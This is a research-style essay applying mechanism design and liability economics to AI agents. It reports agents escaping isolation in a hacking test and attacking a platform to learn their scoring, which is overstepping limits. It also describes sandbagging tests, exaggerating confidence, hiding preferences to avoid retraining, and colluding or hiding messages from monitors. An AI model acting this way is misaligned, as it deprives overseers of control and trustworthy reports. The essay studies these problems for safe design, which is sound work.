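*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this difficulty in accident law. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages a court finds it liable for. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 worth of harm, and a precaution that costs 30 would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 50 in harm on average, so it is worthwhile. But someone with only 500 to lose would save only about 25 on average by taking it, so that person won't.

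Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that a judgment-proof party may also take part in an activity it should avoid. If the activity above is worth 60 to the person, it isn't worth doing, because its total cost is 80 with the precaution and 100 without it. The person goes ahead anyway because they expect to pay only 50 in damages.

Failing to catch offenders and failing to make them pay are easy to confuse because both reduce the expected penalty. Earlier writers used the terms for them interchangeably, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for distinguishing them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters to a designer because, as the formula above shows, a higher fine can compensate for poor detection but has no effect on someone who already cannot pay the existing one.

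Shavell compares the two main remedies that governments use. One is to require participants to own a minimum amount of assets, which restores their incentives but shuts out people with little money, including some whose activities would have been worthwhile. The other is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that can see whether a customer takes the precaution would charge about 50 a year with it and 100 without it, which makes a precaution costing 30 worth buying. An insurer that can't see this has to charge the same premium either way, and the insurance then weakens whatever incentive the customer had to take the precaution.

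*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance as a way to bring expected losses forward and spread them over time, without putting more of the injurer's assets at risk. Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof party has no reason to buy cover for damages it would never pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms respond to limited liability as the theory predicts, and that compulsory insurance can help.

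The problem already affects businesses that sell AI services. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), small companies can offer automated legal help to thousands of users at low cost, and a systematic error could cause damage far beyond what the companies own. Making the AI system itself liable would be worse unless it had assets or insurance, because victims could be left with "empty remedies" (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025).

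A similar effect can arise inside an AI agent's reward function. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses an agent that has a limited budget and stops when the budget runs out, while the person it works for bears any further damage. The paper proves that under certain conditions, the agent chooses a riskier action than that person would want. A larger penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help, because the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget.

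Penalties work less well against irreversible harm. A penalty can prevent harm only by changing a decision beforehand. A fine can return stolen money afterwards, but it can't bring back a life or make a published secret private again. Designers also can't set the penalty by trial and error, as a city can when it raises parking fines until people stop blocking the road, because they would learn that the penalty was too low only after a catastrophic act. And as with deposits that software can destroy, no penalty is certain to deter a malicious participant, whose gain $G$ is unknown.

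### Contracts with gaps

A penalty also needs a rule to say when it applies, and nobody can write a rule for an action they haven't thought of. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out situations that matter, either because the parties did not foresee them or because a court could not check whether they had occurred.

Carroll's survey gives an example of the second kind. A buyer orders a product that costs the seller nothing and will be worth either 40 or 60 to the buyer, depending on its quality. The buyer and seller would like the price to be 20 if the quality is low and 30 if it is high. Both will be able to see the quality, but a court won't.

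They could each report the quality to a neutral third party, who sets the price if the reports agree and cancels the sale if they don't. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but as in the earlier examples, so is a shared lie, such as both always reporting low quality.

John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a remedy for such problems in 1988. Here, the buyer reports the quality first, and the seller may challenge a report of low quality. If the seller does, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the product for 55. If the quality is high, the buyer will accept, since the product is worth 60. The seller therefore gains by challenging a lie, and a buyer who foresees this tells the truth.

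Later work showed that this remedy is fragile. Suppose the buyer and seller each have a small chance of misjudging the quality. A seller who sees high quality but hears the buyer report low quality has to conclude that one of them made a mistake, and can't tell which. The seller is then less willing to challenge the report, so the buyer has less reason to be honest. A seller who wants to hurt the buyer can also trigger the fine by challenging an honest report. And a fine the buyer can't afford doesn't deter lying.

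When a contract leaves out an action, the other party may comply with every written term and still defeat the contract's purpose. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats language model training as such a contract, with the reward as payment. For example, a developer who penalises hate speech might get a model that avoids recognisable hate speech but still expresses harmful biases more subtly.

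Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that, instead of writing longer contracts, the parties should decide in advance who will control an asset in situations the contract does not mention. An owner who can lock the laboratory does not need a clause against every way of misusing it. But control protects the owner only if they notice the danger in time and the other party can't get around the lock.

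### Limiting what an attacker can do

Unlike fines, guards and locks can stop an attacker who doesn't mind being punished. Researchers use security games to study how to allocate guards when there are too few to protect everything. In these games, a defender chooses how to allocate the guards, and an attacker observes the defender's habits before choosing a target.

Suppose an airport has three targets, where a successful attack would cause losses of 10, 6 and 2. A single patrol stops any attack on the target it is guarding. If the patrol always guards the first target, the attacker goes to the second, and the loss is 6. If it moves between the targets on a fixed timetable, the attacker can wait until the patrol leaves the first, and the loss is 10.

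The defender does better to choose at random. Let $v_j$ be the loss at target $j$ and $r_j$ the probability that the patrol is there. An attack on target $j$ then causes an average loss of $v_j(1-r_j)$, and the defender wants the largest of these figures to be as small as possible:

$$\min_{r}\; \max_{j}\; v_j (1 - r_j), \qquad \sum_j r_j = 1 .$$

The solution is to guard the first target with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.375. An attack on either one then causes an average loss of 3.75. The third target needs no protection, because an attack there would cause a loss of only 2.

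The defender can announce these probabilities. An attacker who watches the airport for a year learns nothing that would help, as long as each day's choice stays secret. If an insider leaks that choice, the attacker can always go to the more valuable of the unguarded targets, and the average loss doubles to 7.5.

This calculation makes no assumption about what the attacker wants, so the bound of 3.75 holds for a thief, a terrorist or someone acting at random. This makes it a case of robust safety. A defender who knows more can do better, but at a risk. If the police were sure that the attacker cared only about the first target, they could guard it all the time and prevent any loss, but they could lose 6 if they were wrong.

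Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in August 2007. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California had developed a program, ARMOR, that chose at random when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. It gave more weight to more valuable targets and allowed for several types of attacker, using estimates of what each would gain from a successful attack and lose from a failed one. US air marshals and the Coast Guard later adopted related systems.

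It is hard to say how much safer the program made the airport. In simulations, its schedules did better than spreading patrols evenly, but the simulations relied on the same kind of estimates as the program. Officers at its checkpoints found guns in several vehicles in early 2009, but we don't know how many they would have found with the old schedules, or whether any attacker stayed away. Attacks on airports are so rare that even several years without one would be weak evidence that the program worked.

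The method also depends on a complete list of targets. If the airport in the example had a fuel depot that was left off the list, where an attack would cause a loss of 20, the patrol would never go there and the bound of 3.75 would not apply. The designer has to know where the attacker could strike and whether a patrol could stop the attack, but doesn't have to predict the attacker's motives.

Reducing the possible loss requires less foresight. A shop that takes its cash to the bank every evening limits what a burglar can steal overnight, whether the burglar comes through the door or a tunnel nobody had thought of.

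## Do AI agents meet the assumptions of the theory?

Companies increasingly let AI agents trade, negotiate and divide work with one another. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can plan and take actions such as placing orders or running code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures among such agents into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. It also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and weak security.

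Earlier sections described versions of most of these problems among people and firms. Whether the theory's limits also apply to AI agents depends on what each limit assumes. Some assume nothing about what participants want. For example, three parties cannot reach agreement without signatures if one may be a traitor. The proof holds whatever the traitor does, so it covers a hostile or faulty AI agent.

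Limits that come from incentives also assume that agents will lie when it benefits them. A buyer and a seller cannot complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy because each would lie to get a better price. Two AI agents that always reported their values honestly could make all those trades, but their owners might not want them to be honest. In Myerson's example, where the mediator splits the difference, a seller with a value of 0 does better by claiming 80. An owner who knows this can tell the agent to lie, or switch to a product that lies without being told to. Hammond and colleagues note that users and developers replace agents that perform badly. They also note that bargaining fails because of strategic incentives, so more capable AI won't necessarily prevent these failures.

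When agents work for different owners, these limits can apply even if the agents have no preferences of their own. When one company runs all the agents, the limits apply only if the agents themselves pursue something the company doesn't want. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this can happen when a supervising agent hands out subtasks to others. The supervisor then faces the same difficulty as an employer whose staff know more than the employer and may want something different.

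### Do AI agents have preferences?

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of the claim that AI agents meet the theory's assumptions, including a literal and a metaphorical one. On the literal reading, training makes actions that earn high rewards more likely, and an agent's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the metaphorical reading, preferences are a short description of the agent's stable choices and need not match anything inside the model.

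On the normative reading, coherent preferences are a standard that capable agents should come to meet, because agents with incoherent preferences lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. If the agent holds C, a trader can give it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, charging 1 each time. The agent ends up with the item it started with and has lost 3.

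The metaphorical reading is enough for an auctioneer, because the proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction depends only on which options a bidder chooses, regardless of how it makes the choice.

There is some evidence that language models choose coherently. Bergemann and colleagues cite *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which found that a model's choices in allocation problems often passed standard consistency tests. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes and that a utility function fitted their choices better. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite a study by Seror of about forty models facing moral dilemmas, in which at least one model from each major developer behaved as if it were maximizing a fairly stable moral utility function.

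On the other side, Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, the text given to the model, and Hammond and colleagues mention "troubling inconsistencies" in how models make decisions in simulated crises. Suppose an agent values a painting at 10 under one catalogue description and at 7 under another. It beats a rival bid of 8 only under the first description, so whoever writes the catalogue decides who gets the painting. Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating preferences as conditional on the prompt. That works for a designer who controls the whole prompt, but in most markets other parties write some of the text that an agent reads.

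People are inconsistent too, and economists still model them as rational. Rauba and colleagues defend this as a deliberate simplification and argue that it should suit AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimize an objective. But an agent may learn a different objective from the one its developers used in training, and pursue it coherently. In an experiment that Pierucci and colleagues recount, agents learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end.

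Even strong evidence that AI agents are coherent would not be enough for an incentive guarantee. A spiteful bidder, for example, can be perfectly coherent and still have reason to lie under VCG.

### Rewards in training and penalties afterwards

Mechanism designers usually have to pay for good behaviour, and they cannot take more from people than those people own. Neither limit applies in training because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded. A developer can raise a penalty from 10 to 10,000 by changing a number. Myerson's investors could not afford to get a manager with little wealth to work diligently, but they would not have this problem with an AI agent in training.

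However, on the literal reading, a training reward creates a preference, whereas a wage appeals to one the worker already has. Developers cannot be sure which preference they are creating. For example, the agents in the video game were rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right.

A deployed agent typically owns nothing, so any fine falls on the person or company that runs it. Fines may still help, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully. Hammond and colleagues see two legal obstacles. Nobody may be liable if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it. When several agents cause harm together, it may also be unclear how to divide the responsibility, although courts could use existing rules on joint liability.

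Other penalties act on the agent itself. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for AI versions of the tools that competition authorities use. The table lists some of their proposals and a weakness of each.

| Tool used on people and firms | Version for AI agents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Negative rewards in training, or a lower reputation score | It is hard to trace collusion to a particular agent or part of its training |
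| Restrictions on conduct | Removing communication channels, shared memory or tools | They can also prevent useful cooperation |
| Debarment | Temporary or permanent exclusion from a platform | The owner can relaunch the agent under a new identity |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first agent to report collusion and hand over its logs | The agents must have a penalty to fear |

Excluding an agent from a marketplace is a weak penalty if its owner can return cheaply. If exclusion would cost the owner 100 in lost business, but a new account that lets the agent return costs 2, the owner loses only 2 when caught. If the marketplace catches half of all violations, the expected loss per violation is 1, not 50. Idowu and colleagues observe that developers can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost, and that there is no accepted standard for when an altered model counts as a new one. The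 remedy is similar to the one for false-name bids. Hammond and colleagues recommend giving agents unique identifiers, which would let them build up reputations. However, an identifier deters misconduct only if owners cannot easily get another.

### Copies of one model

If the participants are copies of one model, it may be unrealistic to assume that one changes its report while the others keep theirs, because whatever leads one copy to lie may lead the rest to lie too.

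Suppose two suppliers each leave their pricing to an AI agent. Each earns 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The low price is a dominant strategy, so customers should be safe from collusion. But suppose each agent assigns probability $p$ to the other making the same choice as it does. It then expects $3p$ from the high price and $p + 5(1-p)$ from the low one, so the high price looks better whenever $p$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

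Two copies that reason this way would keep prices high without communicating. Hammond and colleagues trace the idea to several writers, including Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. Critics object that neither agent's choice causes the other's, so each would still earn more by charging less. A designer needs to know whether the models actually reason this way. UK AISI warns that AI systems that cannot communicate may coordinate on different actions than people would, which would make their collusion harder to detect.

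Copies of a model can also fail together. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of underlying models, because leading models are expensive to build, and even competing models share much of their training data. Correlated failures undermine guarantees that hold only while the number of failed participants stays below a limit. Suppose a group of ten agents can withstand three failures, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of more than three failures is about 2 in a million if the agents fail independently, but 1% if they always fail together.

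- If the failures are independent, the chance of four or more is about two in a million.
- If the ten agents run on five independent models, two on each, and agents on the same model always fail together, the chance rises to about one in a thousand.
- If all ten run on one model and always fail together, it is one in a hundred.

The same problem affects oversight, because many AI safety proposals use one model to check another, and a copy may share the blind spots of the model it checks. For these schemes to work, the models must be "independent" in some sense, and UK AISI lists defining that sense as an open problem.

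Uniformity also has advantages. A weakness found in one copy can be corrected in all of them, and an operator who knows which agents share a model can treat them as one participant, as Green and Laffont suggested for known coalitions. But sharing a model does not prove that agents are colluding. In the two-item auction where bidder 1 values the pair at 2, suppose bidders 2 and 3 are strangers who each value one item at 1.5. Under VCG they win and pay 0.5 each. If the operator treats them as one bidder because they use the same model, they pay 2 in total.

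### Messages that turn an honest agent

The theory normally takes each participant's type as given. The designer may not know it, but other participants' messages don't change it. Language models, however, receive both instructions and information as text, so a message from another participant may change what an agent tries to do.

Hammond and colleagues describe several demonstrations from 2024. Lee and Tiwari wrote malicious instructions that each affected agent automatically passed on to others. Gu and colleagues showed that a single manipulated image could spread through a network of up to a million agents, and that the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for instance, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

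The thresholds for malicious participants rest on the assumption that their number is fixed. With AI agents, an attacker can increase that number during the game by sending messages that turn other agents malicious, and a message that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on others. Bribing a thousand people usually means promising something to each of them, but sending the same text to a thousand agents costs almost nothing.

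People also change their minds, and con artists exploit this. A designer can protect AI agents by limiting what they read. For example, a sealed bid that is just a number cannot contain instructions. But agents must read sellers' descriptions to compare products and read offers to negotiate, so this protection is available only for simple tasks.

Developers can change an agent's type too. UK AISI notes that, unlike in most economic models, training can alter an AI's utility function in response to what it has done. Suppose an agent wants to keep a preference that its developer would dislike. If it reports the preference honestly, the developer retrains it, so the agent does better to hide it. The developer could promise not to retrain agents that report such preferences, but keeping that promise would mean leaving the unwanted preference in place.

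### Actions outside the rules

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills, although the AI company OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

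The separation between participants failed, and the agents investigated the scoring that was supposed to direct them. A rule that rewards a high score gives participants a reason to raise the score by any available means, but the theory covers only the means listed in the rules.

Agents' behavior in a hacking test does not show how they would behave in an auction, because the test gives them tools for breaking into systems, whereas an auction platform can limit them to submitting a bid. Designers can restrict AI agents much more tightly than they can restrict people. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, forbidding an action is equivalent to giving it an infinite penalty. But this does not hold for a restriction that agents can get around, and an agent with few permissions is also less useful.

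Restrictions on individual agents may not contain a group of them. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Jones and colleagues (2024) on combining models that each seem safe when tested alone. An attacker could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model.

It is also hard to stop agents from conspiring if they have to exchange text. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), one model tried to hide a message for another in ordinary writing while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and the trend suggests that newer ones would do better.

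### Promises that programs can keep

People who collude often cannot enforce their agreements. In the pricing example, either supplier could earn 5 instead of 3 by breaking an agreement to charge the high price.

AI agents may be able to solve this problem by reading each other's code. Suppose a supplier submits a program that charges the high price if the other supplier's program is identical and the low price otherwise. If both suppliers submit this program, both charge the high price and earn 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program charges the low price, and the supplier who switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, even if they meet only once and no court would enforce their agreement. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

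UK AISI suggests that AI systems could make credible commitments by sharing parts of their code or reasoning, and that some standard equilibrium concepts may then be too narrow. Such commitments would weaken defences that rely on colluders betraying each other, such as leniency programmes.

So far the danger is mostly theoretical. Hammond and colleagues report that mutual transparency of this kind has "yet to find practical applications". The simple rule above fails if the two programs differ by a single space. More flexible rules need one agent to predict another, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that researchers can interpret only in part. Rauba and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. An agent would also need proof that the code it had read was the code the other party was running.

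The ability to make binding promises also has good uses. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could commit to erasing confidential information after using it, which no person can reliably do. A company might then let the agent inspect its accounts during a negotiation. But the same ability makes threats more credible. Victims of ransomware, for example, are more likely to pay if they are certain of getting their data back.

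### What a designer can observe

Before releasing an AI agent, a developer can run it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which an employer cannot do with an employee. A platform can also log every message the agent sends and every tool it uses. These are advantages over the usual setting in economics, where a principal sees only the result of the agent's work.

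Rauba and colleagues argue that much is still hidden. A supervising agent does not automatically see what the agent it supervises has read. Nobody can read an agent's plans directly from the numbers that make up the model. Checking every step may take as long as doing the work, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

Rauba and colleagues divide the resulting problems as economists do. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action. An agent that behaves well to gain trust, and plans to misuse it later, is a case of adverse selection, or hidden information. The standard remedies for moral hazard are better monitoring and rewards for results, while the remedy for adverse selection is tests that distinguish good agents from bad. Rauba and colleagues concede that the comparison is imperfect, because it is unclear what a "contract"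 with an AI agent would be. They suggest treating the model's public release as the start of the contract.

Tests work best when agents cannot recognise them. Bergemann and colleagues propose that designers control how much an agent can learn about whether it is being tested. Suppose an agent would gain 10 by misbehaving in real use, and one in five apparent opportunities to misbehave is a test. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if $0.8 \times 10$ exceeds 0.2 times what the agent loses by failing a test, so a loss of more than 40 deters it. If the agent can tell tests from real use nine times in ten, then among the opportunities that look real to it, 36 are real for every one that is a test, and the loss would have to exceed 360. An agent that always recognised tests could pass them all, and no penalty for failing would affect its behaviour in real use.

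### Can institutions replace alignment?

Researchers call a model aligned if it acts on the values and intentions of the people it serves. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training alone cannot ensure alignment once agents can pursue their own goals and deceive their overseers, so they want to rely mainly on outside institutions. In their proposal, a public rulebook lists forbidden actions, a monitor watches for violations, and a controller moves offenders from "active" through "warning" and "fined" to "suspended". Offenders that then comply can move back up.

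If $S$ is the sanction and $\Delta u_i$ is the most that agent $i$ could gain by breaking the rules, compliance is the best response when

$$S > \Delta u_i .$$

They conclude that agents will comply "regardless of internal preferences". That goes too far, because the calculation subtracts the sanction from the agent's utility, which assumes the agent minds being sanctioned. It also assumes the monitor catches every violation.

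The proof also covers only agents that deviate alone, although Pierucci and colleagues are particularly concerned about collusion. In the pricing example, an agent that raises its price alone loses money, so the formula implies that no sanction is needed. But two agents that raise their prices together gain 2 each. A sanction that deters collusion must exceed what each member of the coalition could gain.

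Another argument for institutions is that they are easier to check. Among 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs that might interact badly. Pierucci and colleagues propose to verify the rules once and then monitor only the 100 individual agents. This saves work when a violation is visible in one agent's conduct. But collusion often shows up only when a monitor compares several agents, so the monitor would still have to examine the pairs.

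The case for aligning each model rests on these gaps. Incentives work through an agent's preferences, so a designer who does not know those preferences cannot be sure that any sanction will be effective. A sanction imposed after an irreversible act also comes too late. Pierucci and colleagues themselves describe safety training as crucial and their institutions as a complement to it.

Alignment is not sufficient either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Two perfectly obedient pricing agents could also collude against customers because their owners want higher profits. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat alignment and control as "a joint design problem", in which how much freedom the rules should leave an agent depends on what its developer knows about its preferences.

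## Mechanisms designed for misaligned AI agents

A misaligned agent is an AI agent whose preferences differ from those of the people it acts for. Bergemann and colleagues have adapted mechanism design to such agents. In their setting, the designer doesn't know what an agent wants or what it can do, and also needs the agent to act. An auctioneer who gets honest bids can just hand over the painting, but a company that gets an honest answer from an AI agent about its programming skills still has to rely on the agent to write the program.

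### Honesty and obedience

In this framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out, and its information, meaning what it believes now and how much it will be able to find out. The designer doesn't know the type but has a probability for each possibility. Events then happen in this order:

1. The agent reports a type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. Both can depend on the report.
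3. The agent privately learns something about the state of the world, $\theta$.
4. The agent acts, and receives its own utility plus the reward.

The report can be a test score, an interview, a record of good behaviour in a trial period, or anything else the developer uses to decide what the agent may do next.

An agent can hide its ability to solve a hard problem by failing on purpose, but it can't fake that ability, because it would have to solve the problem. Formally, type $t$ can claim to be type $\hat t$ only if it can pass every test that $\hat t$ can. No comparable test exists for preferences, so any agent can claim to have good ones.

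The rules must make it best for each agent to be honest and then to obey. If $a_t$ is the action that the mechanism recommends to type $t$, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(a_t,\theta) + r(t,a_t,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(d,\theta) + r(\hat t,d,\theta)\big]$$

for every type $\hat t$ that $t$ can pass for and every other way of acting $d$. Checking honesty and obedience separately isn't enough, because an agent can combine a lie with disobedience. For example, a coding agent could fail a hacking test on purpose, receive the wide access that its developer gives to harmless models, and then use that access to break into something.

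Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If a designer can achieve an outcome in equilibrium under any set of rules, it can also achieve that outcome with rules under which every type reports honestly and follows the recommendation. The proof is close to the classical one, with an extra step to check that a strong agent claiming to be weak could also have sent the weak agent's message under the old rules. It could, because it can pass the same tests. As in the classical version, the principle guarantees only that honesty and obedience are one equilibrium, possibly among several. The paper leaves stronger requirements that could rule out collusion to later work.

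Even with free and unlimited rewards, a designer can't achieve some goals because of what it can't observe. Suppose an agent learns whether a share is about to rise or fall. Its owner wants it to buy before a rise and sell before a fall, but the agent gains 1 each time it does the opposite. If the reward depends only on whether the agent buys or sells, the reward for buying must be at least 1 higher than the reward for selling to make it buy before a rise, and at least 1 lower to make it sell before a fall. No rewards can do both, however large they are. An owner who can also see what the share price did afterwards can easily solve this by paying a little more than 1 for every correct trade.

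When rewards depend only on the report and the action, the general condition is that the agent must not gain in total from any reshuffling of the recommended actions among the things it might learn. A similar condition applies to reshuffling the types it might report.

### When it helps to ask an agent about itself

AI companies commonly use capability tests to decide what a model may do. If a lower score brings more freedom, a capable model has a reason to fail on purpose, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

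Their model of sandbagging can be illustrated by an agent that spends a client's money. The right amount to spend, $\theta$, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees $\theta$ but would like to spend $b$ more, where $b$ is its bias. The client's loss is the square of the difference between $\theta$ and what the agent spends. The client never sees $\theta$ but can set a spending limit.

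If the client knows the bias $b$, the best limit is $1-b$. When a limit of $\bar a$ constrains the agent, it overspends by up to $b$ or underspends by up to $1-\bar a$. These errors balance when the two maximums are equal. More biased agents should therefore have tighter limits.

Now suppose there are two equally likely types of agent. The weaker type can handle amounts up to 0.9 and the stronger type amounts up to 1, and the client can test for this.

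- If the weaker agent has a bias of 0.3 and the stronger one a bias of 0.1, the client wants limits of 0.7 and 0.9. The stronger agent has no reason to fail the test, because it would get a tighter limit. The weaker agent would like the limit of 0.9 but can't pass. The client does as well as if it knew each agent's bias.
- If the biases are the other way round, the client wants a limit of 0.9 for the weaker agent and 0.7 for the stronger one. The stronger agent would then fail the test on purpose. The client can do no better than to give both the same limit, about 0.78, and might as well not have tested them.

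Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any range of capabilities, within the class of rules that set an upper limit. Testing is fully effective if bias falls as capability rises, and useless if bias rises with capability. If moderately capable agents are the most biased, the best rules set the same limit for a range of them and a looser one for agents that prove they are very capable.

This result is hard to apply because the designer has to know how bias changes with capability, which is one of the main things AI researchers disagree about. It also relies on tests that nobody can fake, and an agent that obtained the answers in advance could pass for a stronger one.

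Tests of capability also can't separate agents that are all equally capable. If their biases have mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and none of the biases is too large, the best the client can do is to set a single limit of

$$\bar a = 1 - \sqrt{\bar b^{\,2} + \sigma^2}.$$

Uncertainty about the bias tightens the limit, just as a larger average bias does. Bergemann and colleagues measure "interpretability" by how small this uncertainty is, and find that it becomes more valuable as the average bias falls. When the average bias is large, a more predictable agent can even be worse for the client. If training always produces a bias of 0.4, the client's average loss under the best limit is 0.075. If training produces 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, the loss falls to 0.073, because the limit restrains the more biased agent, while the less biased one makes better choices where it is free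 to choose.

These examples cover one decision. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents that act repeatedly, so a designer can reward present behaviour with future permissions. Tian finds that if an agent's actions remain hidden, knowing its type is not generally enough for the designer to achieve the best possible result. Revealing everything that monitoring has found can also be a mistake, because what an agent learns changes its incentives.

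### Asking an agent how confident it is

Instead of testing what an agent can do in general, a developer can ask how likely it is to succeed at the task in hand. A coding agent might be allowed to make a change by itself if it reports at least 90% confidence, and otherwise have to ask. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent can't always have all three of these properties:

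- Helpfulness: it chooses the most valuable action.
- Calibration: its reported confidence equals its true chance of success.
- Autonomy: it never has to ask for approval.

The impossibility itself is simple. For some tasks, the most valuable action has less than the required chance of success, and an honest report then means asking for approval. Under a strict threshold, an agent can have any two of the properties. It can ask permission when it is unsure, exaggerate its confidence, or choose a safer but less valuable action. (The last option requires that a safe enough action exists for every task.)

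The paper's more useful results concern how much an agent will exaggerate. Let $p$ be the true chance of success, $r$ the reported confidence and $R$ the value of the task. If training puts weight $w_C$ on calibration and $w_A$ on acting alone, the agent maximizes

$$-\,w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)\,R,$$

where $q(r)$ is the probability of approval. Without the second term, honesty would be best. With a threshold of $r_0$, an agent whose true chance is below the threshold gains by reporting $r_0$ whenever $w_A R > w_C (r_0-p)^2$.

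Suppose the threshold is 0.9, $R$ is 1 and calibration has 25 times the weight of autonomy. An agent with a 75% chance of success loses $25 \times 0.15^2 \approx 0.56$ by claiming 90% and gains 1, so it exaggerates. An agent with a 60% chance would lose 2.25 for the same gain, so it reports honestly. Agents exaggerate when their chance of success is between 70% and 90%. A heavier weight on calibration narrows this range but can't eliminate it. Even at 10,000 times the weight of autonomy, agents less than one percentage point below the threshold still claim to meet it.

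A developer who understands this can allow for it by raising the threshold. If agents should act alone whenever their chance of success is at least 70%, requiring a reported chance of 90% approves exactly those agents, even though many of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works only if calibration has enough weight relative to autonomy. If its weight were only 6.25 times that of autonomy, every agent with a chance of 60% or more would be willing to claim certainty, so no threshold could approve the agents at 70% and reject those at 65%. The developer also has to know the weights, and the calculation assumes that successful tasks are all worth the same to the agent.

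Common calibration checks can miss the problem. An agent that succeeds 92% of the time overall could report 92% for every task. Its reports would be accurate on average and always pass the threshold, but they would not show which tasks are risky. Even with a separate check on each kind of task, detecting an exaggeration of size $\Delta$ takes a number of observations proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so a 1-point exaggeration takes about a hundred times as many as a 10-point one.

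Lovén and colleagues also tested five predictions in 540 versions of an experiment in which a model produces several answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. All five held, and held again with two other model families.

The paper suggests two ways to get honest reports, both of which give up some autonomy. Developers can enforce honest reporting and hand doubtful tasks to a trusted person or a more capable system. Or they can use a separate model, the critic, that estimates the agent's chance of success and is rewarded only for accuracy. The critic has to know as much about the task as the agent does. A copy of the agent's model is an obvious choice, but it might share the agent's errors or cooperate with it.

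### Scoring agents against each other

When a designer has several agents, each one's report can help to check the others. In Bergemann and colleagues' version of this idea, the designer knows what each type of agent would believe about the other agents. With two agents, write $\beta(t_j \mid \hat t_i)$ for the probability that an agent of type $\hat t_i$ would give to the other being of type $t_j$. If agent $i$ reports $\hat t_i$ and the other reports $\hat t_j$, agent $i$'s reward is

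$$\Lambda\Big[\,2\beta(\hat t_j \mid \hat t_i) - \sum_{t_j}\beta(t_j \mid \hat t_i)^2\Big] - u_{\hat t_i}(a,\theta)$$

if the agents take recommended actions $a$, and minus infinity otherwise.

The expression in square brackets is a score for predicting the other agent's report. An agent expects the highest score when it reports the type whose beliefs match its own. The last term cancels whatever an agent of the reported type would get from the actions themselves. The multiplier $\Lambda$ makes the score matter more than any other benefit of lying.

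If every type has different beliefs about the others, and $\Lambda$ is large enough, the designer can get the agents to carry out any plan they are capable of, whatever their goals. This result is much stronger than mechanism design usually offers, but it relies on rewards being free and unlimited. The required $\Lambda$ is the largest possible gain from lying divided by the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. If an agent could gain 1 by lying, and one type believes another agent is honest with probability 0.50 while a different type believes the probability is 0.51, then $\Lambda$ has to be 5,000. Small errors in the designer's estimates of these beliefs could easily matter more than the difference between them.

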